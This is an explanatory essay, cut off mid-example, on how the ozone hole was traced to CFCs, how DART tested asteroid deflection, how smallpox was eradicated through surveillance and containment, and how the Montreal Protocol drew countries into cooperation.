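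This was strong evidence for chlorine, but it did not end the argument. Zurer (1987), in *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole*, reported that supporters of the rival theories had shouted at each other at a meeting that June. The group that measured the chlorine monoxide had just corrected its figures for another gas, which made critics suspicious. Ground-based instruments at a single site also could not show how the air was moving.

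### The flights of 1987

To settle the matter, NASA organised a roughly $10 million campaign from Punta Arenas, in the far south of Chile. Its partners included the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an industry body. An ER-2, a version of the U-2 spy plane, carried one pilot and 14 experiments into the hole. A larger DC-8 flew underneath, carrying scientists and seven more experiments. *The 1987 Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment* (Krueger, Ardanuy and colleagues, 1988) records 12 flights by the ER-2 and 13 by the DC-8. Satellite maps of the hole reached Chile within three or four hours, so the planners knew where to send the aircraft.

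The flights began in August, before most of the ozone had gone. As the ER-2 flew south past 65 degrees on 23 August, chlorine monoxide levels rose sharply while ozone levels hardly changed. NOAA's *Research Overview* shows that by 16 September, ozone was low wherever chlorine monoxide was high, and the two plotted lines were close to mirror images.

The August flight showed that chlorine monoxide rose before most of the ozone was lost. Anderson, Brune and Proffitt (1989), in *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex*, report that it had already reached 800 parts per trillion when only about 15 per cent of the ozone had gone. This order made it unlikely that polar air had little ozone and a lot of chlorine monoxide for unrelated reasons, a possibility that the September flight alone would have left open.

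The following year, Hartmann, Watson and colleagues weighed the evidence in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, written for an international assessment. They found that there was enough chlorine monoxide to destroy the ozone about as fast as it had disappeared, if chemists understood the reactions correctly. The evidence also counted heavily against the circulation theory, which attributed the loss to rising air. Rising air would also have carried up other gases from near the ground, but the amounts of those gases stayed roughly constant through September while ozone fell.

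Much of the cooling in the Antarctic stratosphere was probably a result of the ozone hole. Ozone warms the air there by absorbing sunlight, so losing ozone cools it. Temperatures had fallen over the years in October and November but barely in August and September, although most of the loss happens in September. Weather still mattered, because winds circling Antarctica kept the air inside cold and separate. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledged that no model yet explained why the losses had grown so quickly since the late 1970s.

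### How much proof each decision had

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, the same day as the flight that produced the mirror-image graph. NOAA's *Publications* dates the campaign's first fact sheet to 30 September. The scientists presented their full results in May 1988. *Ozone Depletion at the Poles*, an article from later that year, concluded that the results left no doubt that CFCs were mainly responsible. The main journal papers came out in 1989.

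| Decision | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|
| The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans, 1978 | CFCs were accumulating and laboratory work supported the mechanism, but nobody had observed a loss of ozone |
| Governments agree in Vienna to cooperate on research, March 1985 | No published discovery of the hole, which came two months later |
| Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | The hole was real and the 1986 measurements pointed to chlorine, but the aircraft results were not out |
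| Governments agree in London to phase out CFCs, June 1990 | The aircraft results had tied the hole to chlorine from CFCs |

The proof therefore came too late for the first agreement but in time for the much stricter one in 1990. It is less clear how much the discovery of the hole influenced the first agreement. UKRI, the British public body that funds Antarctic research, says that the discovery led directly to the agreement, and cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that it would otherwise have come five to ten years later. Bhartia and McPeters think that the discovery arguably had no direct influence on the signing, since plans to phase out the chemicals were already under way, but that it did much to make people accept the controls. The negotiators knew about the hole, because The New York Times had printed a satellite image of it in November 1985. The hole could have made them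 hurry even though its cause had not yet been proved.

The case against CFCs was still unproven when countries agreed to limit them in 1987, but it was more than plausible because it had already survived several serious tests. It would have collapsed if researchers had found that the gases disappeared quickly near the ground, or that chlorine reacted only slowly with ozone. The solar theory was also plausible, but it failed its first serious test.

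Restricting CFCs by mistake would also have done less harm than allowing them by mistake. If CFCs had turned out to be harmless, governments could have lifted the controls and the industry would have lost some money. But nobody could have removed the chlorine from the stratosphere if they were harmful. Replacing the lost ozone was not practical either, since producing the whole layer takes about three times the power humanity generated in 1970, according to an estimate Solomon cites.

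The ozone loss was much larger than the models had predicted. Before this was known, uncertainty about the science had seemed to favour waiting, because the loss might have been smaller. If governments had waited for the aircraft results before agreeing to any controls, about half of Antarctica's October ozone would already have been gone when they started. Instead they agreed in 1987 to limited controls and regular reviews of the evidence, which let them tighten the rules once they had proof.

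## Testing a remedy before it is needed: asteroid deflection

Governments could protect the ozone layer by banning the chemicals that damaged it, but an asteroid on course to hit the Earth has to be pushed aside. There may be only one chance to get it right, so it makes sense to test the method on a harmless asteroid first. NASA did this in 2022, 55 years after students worked on asteroid deflection as a class assignment.

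### Project Icarus

Icarus, an asteroid more than a kilometre wide, was due to pass the Earth in June 1968, and astronomers assured the public that it would miss. In January 1967 Paul Sandorff, an engineer who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked 21 students to suppose that it would hit. They had 70 weeks to stop it and could use only existing technology, according to *The students who developed a plan to stop Armageddon* (Degroot, 2025).

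The students concluded that early detection mattered most, because a modest push years ahead would be enough. With 70 weeks left, it was too late for that. Blowing Icarus up would have taken a bomb about 50 times as powerful as the largest in the American arsenal, and the fragments could still have devastated the Earth. They decided to send six Saturn V Moon rockets, each carrying a hydrogen bomb equivalent to 100 million tons of TNT. The first bomb would explode about 30 metres from the asteroid and vaporise its surface, and the escaping vapour would push the asteroid the other way. The other bombs would push it again or destroy any fragments heading for the Earth.

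The students gave the plan a 71 per cent chance of success, but they had no way to check that figure because nobody had ever moved an asteroid. The plan was supposed to use existing technology, yet by their own comparison each bomb would have been about five times as powerful as any the United States had. Icarus passed safely, and governments funded neither a search nor a defence.

### How hard to push, and how early

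The Earth travels its own width along its orbit in about seven minutes, so an asteroid that arrives a few minutes early or late will miss. If a spacecraft rams the asteroid, the change in the asteroid's speed is

Δv = β · m · v / M

where m is the spacecraft's mass, v its speed at impact and M the asteroid's mass. The factor β (beta) counts the extra push from debris. If the spacecraft simply buried itself in the asteroid, β would be 1. But an impact throws rock back out of the crater, which pushes the asteroid forward just as exhaust pushes a rocket. If the debris adds as much push as the spacecraft itself, β is 2.

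DART, the spacecraft NASA used for its test, weighed about 580 kilograms and hit the asteroid Dimorphos at 6.1 kilometres per second. Early estimates put the asteroid's mass at about 4.3 billion kilograms and β at about 3.6. The change in speed is then 3.6 × 580 × 6,100 ÷ 4,300,000,000, or about 0.003 metres per second.

A change of three millimetres per second can be enough because its effect accumulates. An asteroid that loses a little speed drops into a slightly smaller orbit, which it completes sooner. On a nearly circular orbit, losing a millionth of its speed shortens each trip around the Sun by three millionths, so the asteroid moves further ahead of its original course with every orbit. After a time t, a change in speed of Δv has shifted it along its orbit by roughly 3 · Δv · t. A change of 1 centimetre per second, made ten years before a predicted impact, moves it about 9,500 kilometres,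 which is more than the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres. A change of 2.7 millimetres per second takes about 25 years to move it by one Earth radius.

The table applies this rule to asteroids heading for the centre of the Earth. It assumes they are all as dense as Dimorphos and respond to an impact in the same way, and it includes no safety margin.

| Time between push and collision | Change in speed needed | DART-sized impacts, asteroid 150 m wide | 300 m wide | 1 km wide |
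|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.7 mm/s | 3 | 20 | 720 |
| 25 years | 2.7 mm/s | 1 | 8 | 290 |
| 50 years | 1.3 mm/s | 1 | 4 | 150 |

The numbers rise so steeply because doubling an asteroid's width makes it eight times as heavy. Heavier spacecraft would reduce the numbers, but the lead time also has to cover building the spacecraft and flying to the asteroid. NASA spent more than four years designing and building DART, which then flew for ten months. On that schedule, the eight years of warning for 2024 YR4 would have left about three years for the push to take effect.

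Detection and deflection are therefore worth little without each other. A spacecraft cannot deflect an asteroid that nobody has found in time. A survey without a means of deflection could help people evacuate a city, but it could not save them from an asteroid that threatened the whole world.

### Three ways to move an asteroid

A kinetic impactor, such as DART, rams the asteroid. In a 2010 report, the National Research Council considered this method suitable for asteroids several hundred metres wide, and perhaps up to a kilometre, given decades of warning. Deflecting the largest of these would take several spacecraft much heavier than DART. An asteroid only 60 metres wide has about a sixteenth of the mass of Dimorphos, so an impact like DART's might break it up instead of moving it in one piece.

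A gravity tractor is a spacecraft that deflects an asteroid without touching it. It hovers nearby with its engines running, and the weak gravity between the two slowly pulls the asteroid along. The astronauts Edward Lu and Stanley Love, who proposed the idea in 2005, calculated that a 20-tonne spacecraft could deflect a 200-metre asteroid by hovering beside it for a year, given about 20 years' lead time. It would work the same way on solid rock or loose rubble, and its operators could measure the effect as they went. But the pull is far too weak to deflect a large asteroid or one discovered late.

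Nuclear explosives deliver by far the most energy for their weight. The council considered them the only practical option for asteroids wider than a kilometre, or for smaller ones found too late for other methods. The usual proposal is still an explosion close to the surface, which is what Sandorff's students chose. Nobody has tested this method or a gravity tractor on an asteroid.

### The DART test

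Dimorphos circles a larger asteroid, Didymos, and neither threatens the Earth. NASA chose a pair because the effect of a small push would be easy to measure. Such a push barely changes an asteroid's orbit around the Sun, but it could shorten Dimorphos's 12-hour orbit around Didymos by minutes. Astronomers could time that orbit from the ground, because the pair dims slightly whenever one asteroid casts its shadow on the other.

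Before the test, NASA set its minimum for success as a 73-second cut in the time the asteroid Dimorphos takes to circle the larger asteroid Didymos (Starr, 2026, *First Close-Up Images of Asteroid Struck by NASA Reveal a Giant Crater*). The DART spacecraft steered itself into Dimorphos on 26 September 2022. *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact* (Thomas, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) found that each orbit had become 33 minutes shorter, give or take a minute. Two separate calculations gave the same answer.

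The change was 27 times the 73-second minimum, but that minimum was low. Researchers had expected a change of about seven minutes even if the debris added nothing, and more than 40 minutes if it added a lot. The result was within this range, but the range was so wide that it would have been little help in planning a real defence.

The size of β was harder to establish. Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, calculated from the new orbit that Dimorphos's speed had changed by 2.7 millimetres per second. But nobody had measured Dimorphos's mass, and a heavy asteroid with a high β would have changed speed by the same amount as a light one with a low β. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave a range of 2.2 to 4.9 for β. The widely quoted figure of 3.6 assumed that Dimorphos was as dense as Didymos.

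It probably isn't. Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2026), in *Direct detection of an asteroid’s heliocentric deflection*, measured how the impact had changed the pair's orbit around the Sun, partly using volunteers' timings of Didymos passing in front of stars. The pair's speed had changed by only 11.7 millionths of a metre per second. They used this change and the pair's known combined mass to calculate the total push, then estimated a β of 2.1, give or take 0.3, and a mass for Dimorphos of 2.7 billion kilograms. These figures give almost the same change in Dimorphos's speed as the older ones, about 2.75 millimetres per second.

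In *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2026) simulated the debris until it matched photographs of the real cloud, and found a similar β of 2.13 ± 0.19. In their representative simulation, the fastest 4 per cent of the debris by mass supplied 71 per cent of the extra push.

If β was 2.1, the spacecraft alone would have shortened the orbit by about 16 minutes, not seven. Much of the surprise was therefore that Dimorphos was lighter than the planners had assumed. For a real threat, sending a spacecraft to weigh the asteroid first would help, if there were time.

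### What Hera found

ESA's Hera spacecraft reached the pair in November 2026 to inspect the damage. Before it arrived, ESA had suggested that the crater might be about 20 metres across, according to *First close-up look at asteroid NASA knocked off course* (Greenwood, 2026). Simulations published in 2024 had suggested that there might be no distinct crater, because Dimorphos is a rubble pile, a collection of rocks held together by their own weak gravity.

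The first close-up images, which ESA released on 25 November, show a crater across the whole width of Dimorphos, about 150 metres. The side that DART hit now looks flat. The rest of the surface looks much as it did before, and Starr reports that scientists could recognise individual boulders still in place. Dimorphos used to keep the same face towards Didymos, but now it tumbles. Hundreds of boulders, some as small as footballs, are moving around the two asteroids, according to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026).

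The debris simulations by Song and colleagues implied an initial crater 64 to 96 metres across, smaller than the one in the images. Loose rock may have slid in from the sides and widened the crater, or the simulations may need correcting. Hera's measurement of Dimorphos's mass will provide a firmer test of β. Greenwood reports in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission* that Hera is due to release two small satellites in January 2027, partly to study the asteroid's interior.

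Even a perfect account of Dimorphos would describe only one asteroid. *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (2026) notes that the high β may reflect the target's physical properties. Solid rock might throw out less debris. Cheng and colleagues point out that quite different combinations of strength and porosity can produce the same β, so β can't be used to infer what an asteroid is made of. A crater as wide as the asteroid also raises the question of how much harder a spacecraft could have hit Dimorphos without breaking it apart. If a threatening asteroid broke apart, some fragments could still hit the Earth.

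NASA could also choose both the target and the date, and astronomers had studied the pair for almost 20 years before the impact. DART showed that a spacecraft can hit a small asteroid at high speed and measurably move it, but nobody has yet shown that a space agency could do this at short notice to an asteroid it knew little about.

### The deflection dilemma

In *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro objected that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The chance that an asteroid wider than a kilometre will hit in any one century is only about 1 in 7,000, and they thought misuse by a reckless government or leader could easily be more likely. They supported searching for asteroids but wanted to delay building the means to move them.

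There would be many candidates, because for each asteroid that hits the Earth, a few thousand of the same size pass closer than the Moon.

But aiming an asteroid is much harder than deflecting one. A defender can push too hard and still succeed, whereas an attacker has to get the push almost exactly right. An attacker who had to move an asteroid 300,000 kilometres to hit the Earth could get the push wrong by only about 2 per cent. Four years after the DART impact, scientists still don't know its β to within 2 per cent. Moving an asteroid that far in ten years would also take a change in speed more than 100 times the one DART produced. A gravity tractor would give finer control, but its pull is so weak that it could aim only an asteroid that was already going to pass very close to the Earth.

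An asteroid would also be a slow and conspicuous weapon. Astronomers in many countries could see its path change years before it arrived, and the intended victims could try to push it back. A government with nuclear missiles already has a faster way to destroy a city. These are good reasons to think that a government trying to win a war wouldn't use an asteroid, but they are weaker for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't mind waiting.

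The DART test avoided most of the danger that Sagan and Ostro described. It left no weapon in space, and NASA says that it could not have put Didymos on a collision course. By the 3 · Δv · t rule, the impact moves the pair only about 11 kilometres along its orbit in ten years. Testing a method this way adds little danger and gives people years of experience they could not get in an emergency. A permanent fleet of nuclear interceptors would be much harder to justify while astronomers know of no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth.

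### Who would decide

The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, the group of space agencies that met to discuss 2024 YR4 in February 2025, grew out of a recommendation that the United Nations endorsed in 2013. Its members start planning possible missions when an asteroid more than 50 metres wide has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years. They compare the options and advise governments, but they can't order a mission, pay for one or give it legal approval, and no treaty settles who can.

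The choice could set countries against each other, because too weak a push moves the point of impact instead of preventing it. The former astronaut Rusty Schweickart called this "the real deflection dilemma" in 2004. If a DART-sized spacecraft hit an asteroid as heavy as Dimorphos ten years before the asteroid was due to strike the centre of the Earth's disc, the asteroid would shift by about 2,600 kilometres and still hit, possibly in a different country. Even a well-planned mission could have this result if the spacecraft failed partway through a long tow or β turned out lower than expected. Deflection is a best-shot good, but the country providing it could also transfer the danger to people who had no say in the decision.

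Treaties also restrict the use of nuclear devices to deflect asteroids. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids its members to set off nuclear explosions in space, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids stationing nuclear weapons there. The UN Security Council might authorise an exception, but any of its five permanent members could veto it.

Compensation is also unsettled. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a spacecraft is liable for damage the spacecraft causes on the ground. Lawyers have not agreed on whether that would include damage from an asteroid the spacecraft had moved. A country might therefore have to pay if it tried to deflect an asteroid and failed, but not if it left the asteroid alone.

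## Carrying a remedy to every place: smallpox eradication

A single country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but eradicating smallpox depended on every country where people were still catching it. At the start of 1967 there were 31 such countries and territories, with more than a billion inhabitants and 10 to 15 million cases a year. Edward Jenner's vaccine was by then about 170 years old. *40 Years without Smallpox* puts the twentieth-century death toll at 300 million. The last natural case occurred in October 1977, less than 11 years after WHO began an intensified campaign.

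### Why the vaccine was not enough

*Smallpox and its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), WHO's official history, is the fullest account of the campaign. Several of the people who wrote it had run the campaign, and some historians think they give too little credit to work done before 1967.

The closing chapter, *Lessons and Benefits*, explains why the vaccine had achieved so little in the tropics. Heat ruined it, so many vaccinations had no effect. Scientists had produced a heat-stable version in the 1920s, but it was hard to make and few countries used it. Many governments also lacked the staff to keep vaccinating year after year. Industrialised countries had rid themselves of smallpox by the 1950s, but had to keep vaccinating their own people because travellers kept bringing it back.

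In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states set its policy, to eradicate smallpox everywhere. The Soviet Union had stopped the disease at home in 1936 through compulsory vaccination, but cases kept arriving from Afghanistan and Iran. In response to his draft resolution, the Assembly noted that the world was spending more to control smallpox than it would cost to eliminate the disease at its source.

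The Assembly agreed unanimously in 1959. Each affected country was to vaccinate 80 per cent of its people within four or five years. The history's chapter *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* shows that very little money came with the decision. WHO's director-general estimated that vaccinating 977 million people at 10 cents each would cost $97.7 million. WHO's smallpox budget for 1960 was $190,640, about a five-hundredth of that, and no delegate mentioned the difference.

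### The case against trying

Sceptics of eradication had good evidence. In *Man Adapting* (1965), the microbiologist René Dubos argued that even if eradicating a disease was possible, it would probably take so much effort that the money and skill would do more good elsewhere. He also doubted that people would cooperate, writing that where the law required vaccination, many would rather pay a doctor for a certificate than have the vaccine. He predicted that eradication programmes would become "a curiosity item on library shelves", in a passage that Fenner and colleagues reprint.

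The malaria campaign seemed to prove him right. In 1955, WHO had committed itself to eradicating malaria, relying on the insecticide DDT, which stays on a wall for months and kills mosquitoes that rest there after biting someone. Governments and agencies spent about $1.4 billion on the effort between 1957 and 1967. The campaign left out sub-Saharan Africa, where mosquitoes breed all year in many areas. By 1966, a WHO committee had reviewed 42 national programmes and judged progress satisfactory in only 12.

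The leaders of the malaria campaign thought they already had the tools and needed only the discipline to use them. Fred Soper, the strongest advocate of eradication, had eliminated an African malaria mosquito from Brazil in under two years with a staff of about 4,000. In the early 1950s Wilbur Downs, who was studying malaria in Mexico, warned Mexican officials that the clay in adobe walls absorbed DDT and broke it down. By Downs's account, Soper grabbed him by the neck and shook him. Downs's superiors soon closed his project.

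WHO also spent much more money on malaria. From 1959 to 1966, it spent $108 million from all its funds on malaria and $2.4 million on smallpox.

### A budget passed by two votes

In 1966 the director-general asked member states for $2.4 million for smallpox in the 1967 budget. The table compares the increase this would require in three countries' contributions with each country's estimate of its annual spending on routine smallpox vaccination.

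| Country | Extra contribution to WHO | Own routine vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $801,660 | $20 million |
| United Kingdom | $165,210 | $650,000 |
| Czechoslovakia | $25,440 | $1 million |

Later studies raised the estimated cost of vaccination in the United States to almost $150 million. Yet the United States and France both proposed smaller budgets, and the Soviet Union supported the French proposal, which set aside only about $1 million for smallpox. Most of the industrialised countries wanted to slow the growth of WHO's overall budget, and they would save money on vaccination only if dozens of poorer countries eliminated smallpox, which many delegates privately doubted would happen.

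Both proposals failed. The full budget then needed 58 votes and got 60, the narrowest margin by which WHO had ever passed a budget. Developing countries provided much of the support.

The money came to less than $60,000 for each of the 41 countries that shared it, but it also allowed WHO to hire specialists. Until then, WHO had employed at most one smallpox doctor at its headquarters and four or five in the field. The smallpox staff grew to 50 in 1967 and eventually to more than 100.

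### Better vaccine and a simpler needle

The campaign used freeze-dried vaccine, a powder that survived the heat and was mixed with liquid just before use. WHO's smallpox staff insisted that all vaccine in the programmes they supported meet an international standard, whoever supplied it, and laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested samples. Without these tests, a country could have vaccinated millions of people with a useless batch and not found out until the next epidemic.

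The new bifurcated needle used about a quarter as much vaccine as older methods, so a vial meant for 25 people could protect 100. It has two prongs that hold a single drop between them, and the vaccinator pricks the skin with it several times. Almost anyone could learn to use it in a few minutes, and more than 95 per cent of vaccinations succeeded, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, an account of the African campaign.

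D. A. Henderson, the American doctor who directed the campaign, and his colleague Isao Arita also wanted research to continue while the vaccinators worked. Senior WHO officials objected that scientists already knew enough about smallpox, as they had said of malaria. They let the planners mention research only after adding a hope that national governments would help pay for it.

### From vaccinating everyone to finding each case

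William Foege, another American doctor, ran the smallpox programme in eastern Nigeria when an outbreak began in Ogoja province. His first shipments of vaccine had not arrived. Lane (2006), in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*, describes how Foege asked friends and medical missionaries in the area to vaccinate only the people closest to each patient. The outbreak soon ended. Foege (2011), in *House on Fire*, recalls fighting forest fires for two summers as a young man, when crews stopped a fire by clearing the fuel around it.

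This method of finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating the people around it became known as surveillance and containment. Much earlier, the English city of Leicester had controlled outbreaks in a similar way, by finding and isolating patients. Zhdanov had recommended Leicester's system in 1958, but the Assembly left it out of its resolutions.

Health services in Nigeria reported only about 5 per cent of smallpox cases, so Foege's colleagues went looking for the rest. They showed photographs of patients in markets and schools and asked whether anyone had seen a similar rash. Families had been hiding patients from the smallpox hospitals because they believed patients would die there, so the teams isolated patients at home instead. They then vaccinated everyone who had been in close contact with a patient, since vaccination within about three days of exposure could still prevent the disease.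 Finally, the teams watched these contacts for fever and vaccinated the people around them, in case the teams had missed someone.

The arithmetic shows why this could work better than vaccinating everyone. Suppose each patient infects five others on average when nobody is immune. If a share *v* of the population is immune, that average falls to 5 × (1 − *v*). The disease dies out when the average is below 1, which requires *v* to be more than 1 − 1/5, or 80 per cent.

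But coverage has to reach that level everywhere. If a country has vaccinated 90 per cent of its people but only 40 per cent in one district, each patient in that district can still infect three others. In Central Java, Cohen recounts, a 1969 survey found that vaccinators had reached more than 95 per cent of 23 million people. The province still had over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the people they had missed. The Nigerian city of Abakaliki had an outbreak of 33 cases although 88 per cent of its people had been successfully vaccinated. Most of the patients belonged to a church whose members refused vaccination.

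Containment reduces new infections without requiring high vaccination coverage everywhere. If each patient would otherwise infect five people, and containment prevents 85 per cent of those infections, each patient infects an average of 0.75 people. A hundred cases then lead to 75 more, then 56, and the sixteenth round has about one. At roughly two and a half weeks per round, this takes about nine months.

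The two methods work well together. If half the population is already immune, each patient infects 2.5 others instead of five, and containment has to prevent only a little more than 60 per cent of those infections. Five was also too high an estimate for much of the campaign. Lane reports that one patient rarely infected as many as three others, partly because people with smallpox were usually too ill to move around.

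Vaccination teams in eastern Nigeria stopped smallpox in five months, as a civil war was beginning, after vaccinating only 750,000 of the region's 12 million people. The share of people who were immune was probably higher than this 6 per cent, because many others had been vaccinated earlier or had survived smallpox. Even so, the teams did not need to vaccinate everyone again. Across western and central Africa, 17 of 21 countries were free of smallpox within two years.

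Dubos had expected eradication to fail because people would avoid vaccination. Containment made avoidance less of a problem, since it depended mainly on people who had just seen a relative or neighbour fall ill. Lane found that contacts were easy to trace once they realised the vaccine might save them.

### Clearing India

India has more than 600,000 villages, but fewer than 1 per cent of them had smallpox at any one time. Vaccinators who visited every village equally often would mostly have gone to places without the disease. In September 1973 India and the four other countries where smallpox was still endemic began much more intensive campaigns to find and contain outbreaks. In India, anyone who reported a genuine case could claim a reward, which rose from 25 rupees to 100 as cases became rare.

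Recorded cases and deaths rose at first, and India's 188,000 cases and 31,000 deaths in 1974 made the new method look like a failure. The epidemic was severe, but part of the increase came from better searching. In West Africa, recorded cases had also jumped when teams started looking for them in 1968, then fallen quickly.

India had its last locally acquired smallpox case in May 1975. More than 250,000 people had worked on the campaign there, according to the foreword to Foege's book. Apart from the number of cases, the campaign's managers paid most attention to how long it took to control each outbreak.

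### Which conditions mattered

Smallpox was an unusually good candidate for eradication. Fenner and colleagues point out that it had no animal host from which it could return once people stopped catching it. Survivors were immune for life, and nobody carried the virus for years. The rash was easy to recognise, and infected people without symptoms did not pass the disease on.

| Disease | Animal host | Visible in those who spread it | Lasting immunity | Outcome |
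|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | No | Yes | Yes | Eradicated |
| Yellow fever | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Eradication abandoned |
| Malaria | Rarely, but mosquitoes spread it | Often not | No | Global campaign ended around 1973 |
| Polio | No | Rarely | Yes | Wild virus endemic in two countries |

Yellow fever shows how much an animal host matters. No country in the Americas reported a case for almost a year up to March 1928, but then the disease came back. By 1932 researchers had evidence that it also lived in wild animals in the jungle, where no campaign among people could reach it.

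The malaria campaign is less informative because malaria differs from smallpox in so many ways. There was no malaria vaccine, people could catch the disease repeatedly, and mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT. The campaign might have failed for any of these reasons, even with better management.

Polio is a better test because it shares most of smallpox's advantages, including a good vaccine. But only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, and most infected people never notice they have it. By the time a child is paralysed, the virus may have passed through hundreds of people, so health workers can't rely on vaccinating around the cases they see.

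The international campaign against polio began in 1988, when the disease was endemic in 125 countries. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) reported 48 cases worldwide in the year to 24 October. At one case per 200 infections, that implies nearly 10,000 infections. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) attributed 42 of the cases to Afghanistan, twice the country's total for all of 2025. Afghan officials attributed the rise to refugees returning from Pakistan, the only other country where wild polio is endemic. Pakistan had 31 cases in 2025, down from an estimated 20,000 in the early 1990s, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026).

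A disease that is hard to see is therefore much harder to eradicate, but not impossible. Two of the three types of wild poliovirus have disappeared, mainly because vaccinators reached nearly every child. War and displacement also make eradication harder, but they don't fully explain the difference between polio and smallpox. Health workers eliminated smallpox from Ethiopia and Somalia during armed conflicts, helped by being able to see where the disease was.

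### Cooperation between rivals

Eradication was a weakest-link good, because any country that still had smallpox could reinfect the others. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore shared an interest in helping poorer countries, despite their Cold War rivalry. The Soviet Union, which had recorded 537 imported cases between 1950 and 1957, gave 25 million doses of vaccine a year. The United States paid for much of the work in western and central Africa. The two countries needed little trust in each other, since a dose of vaccine was useful whatever the donor's motives.

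It was harder to get cooperation from governments that wanted to hide outbreaks. In *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, Fenner and colleagues report that Iran, Iraq and Somalia each suppressed news of smallpox cases for a time in the 1970s. WHO could press governments to act but could not force them. War could also undo a country's success. Bangladesh had stopped the disease in 1970, but returning refugees brought it back in 1972.

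Fenner and colleagues report that international support for the campaign came to about $98 million between 1967 and 1979, and that the affected countries spent roughly $200 million more. The United States had been spending about as much as that combined $300 million every two years on its own routine smallpox vaccination, which it ended in 1972. Even so, donors never gave as much as the campaign asked for.

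### What remained

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox, and she died the following month. Parker worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, but investigators never determined how it had reached her. Her mother caught the disease from her and survived.

Her death gave other laboratories a strong reason to destroy their samples or hand them over. Only two now hold the virus with WHO's approval, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia. People still disagree about whether to keep these stocks, as the Center for Global Development notes in its case study of the campaign. Some scientists want live virus for testing new drugs and vaccines. Their opponents fear another escape, which would be more dangerous now that most people have never been vaccinated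 against smallpox. Other samples may also remain undiscovered. In 2014 a scientist clearing out a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health found six forgotten vials of the virus.

Destroying every sample would no longer rule out the return of smallpox. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in the 1990s, and in 2018 a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans reported that it had built a related virus, horsepox, for about $100,000 from pieces of DNA ordered by post. A skilled laboratory could probably make the smallpox virus in a similar way. Companies that sell DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, but someone could still obtain them from any company that doesn't.

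## Making cooperation pay: the Montreal Protocol

Countries lost nothing of value when smallpox was eradicated, but phasing out CFCs meant losing cheap refrigerants, foams and cleaning fluids. In the mid-1980s, factories were making about a million tonnes of CFCs a year. Protecting the ozone layer was also a total-effort good, meaning that the result depended on countries' combined efforts, so each country had a reason to let others go first. Yet countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the Montreal Protocol.

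### A first step that was too small

In 1987, negotiators could not agree to ban CFCs. The United States had proposed eventual cuts of 95 per cent, while the European Community, whose companies exported CFCs, wanted little more than a freeze. They settled on a freeze at 1986 levels, followed by cuts that would halve CFC use from 1998.

Halving emissions would not have stopped the build-up, because the gases last for decades and would still have been released faster than they broke down. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated at the time that emissions had to fall by about 85 per cent just to stop chlorine levels rising.

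The Montreal Protocol made later cuts easy to adopt. When members tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, the new limits bind all of them without further ratification. A two-thirds majority can impose such a change, although members have always agreed without a vote. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

| Meeting | CFC limit for industrialised countries | Other decisions |
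|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from 1998 | A freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 | A fund for poorer countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 | Limits on HCFCs, milder substitutes that still damage ozone |
| Kigali, 2016 | Already zero | Cuts in HFCs, substitutes that spare ozone but warm the climate |

Getting every member to ratify an amendment takes longer. Ten years after the Kigali meeting, 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment adopted there, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

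The treaty also required members to review the evidence at least every four years. One panel of experts assesses the science, another the effects on health and the environment, and a third the available substitutes. Many members of the third panel were engineers from companies that used the chemicals. The panel went through the uses one by one and reported where a replacement already worked. Edward Parson, in the 2003 history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, gives this panel much of the credit for the speed of the later cuts. Diplomats could not have judged whether a factory could clean circuit boards without CFCs. Once the panel reported that a company was already doing so, competitors who said it was impossible had to explain why.

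### Why joining was better than staying out

Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling CFCs to those countries or buying goods from them, such as refrigerators, that contained CFCs. A country that had not joined could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits. The restrictions stopped manufacturers from moving to countries outside the treaty. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett argues that the restrictions also changed each country's decision about whether to join.

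As a simplified example, suppose there are ten identical countries. Cutting CFCs costs a country 4 units and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each gains 10 − 4 = 6. But a country that cuts gets back only 1 of the 4 it spends, so it does better by not cutting, whatever the others do.

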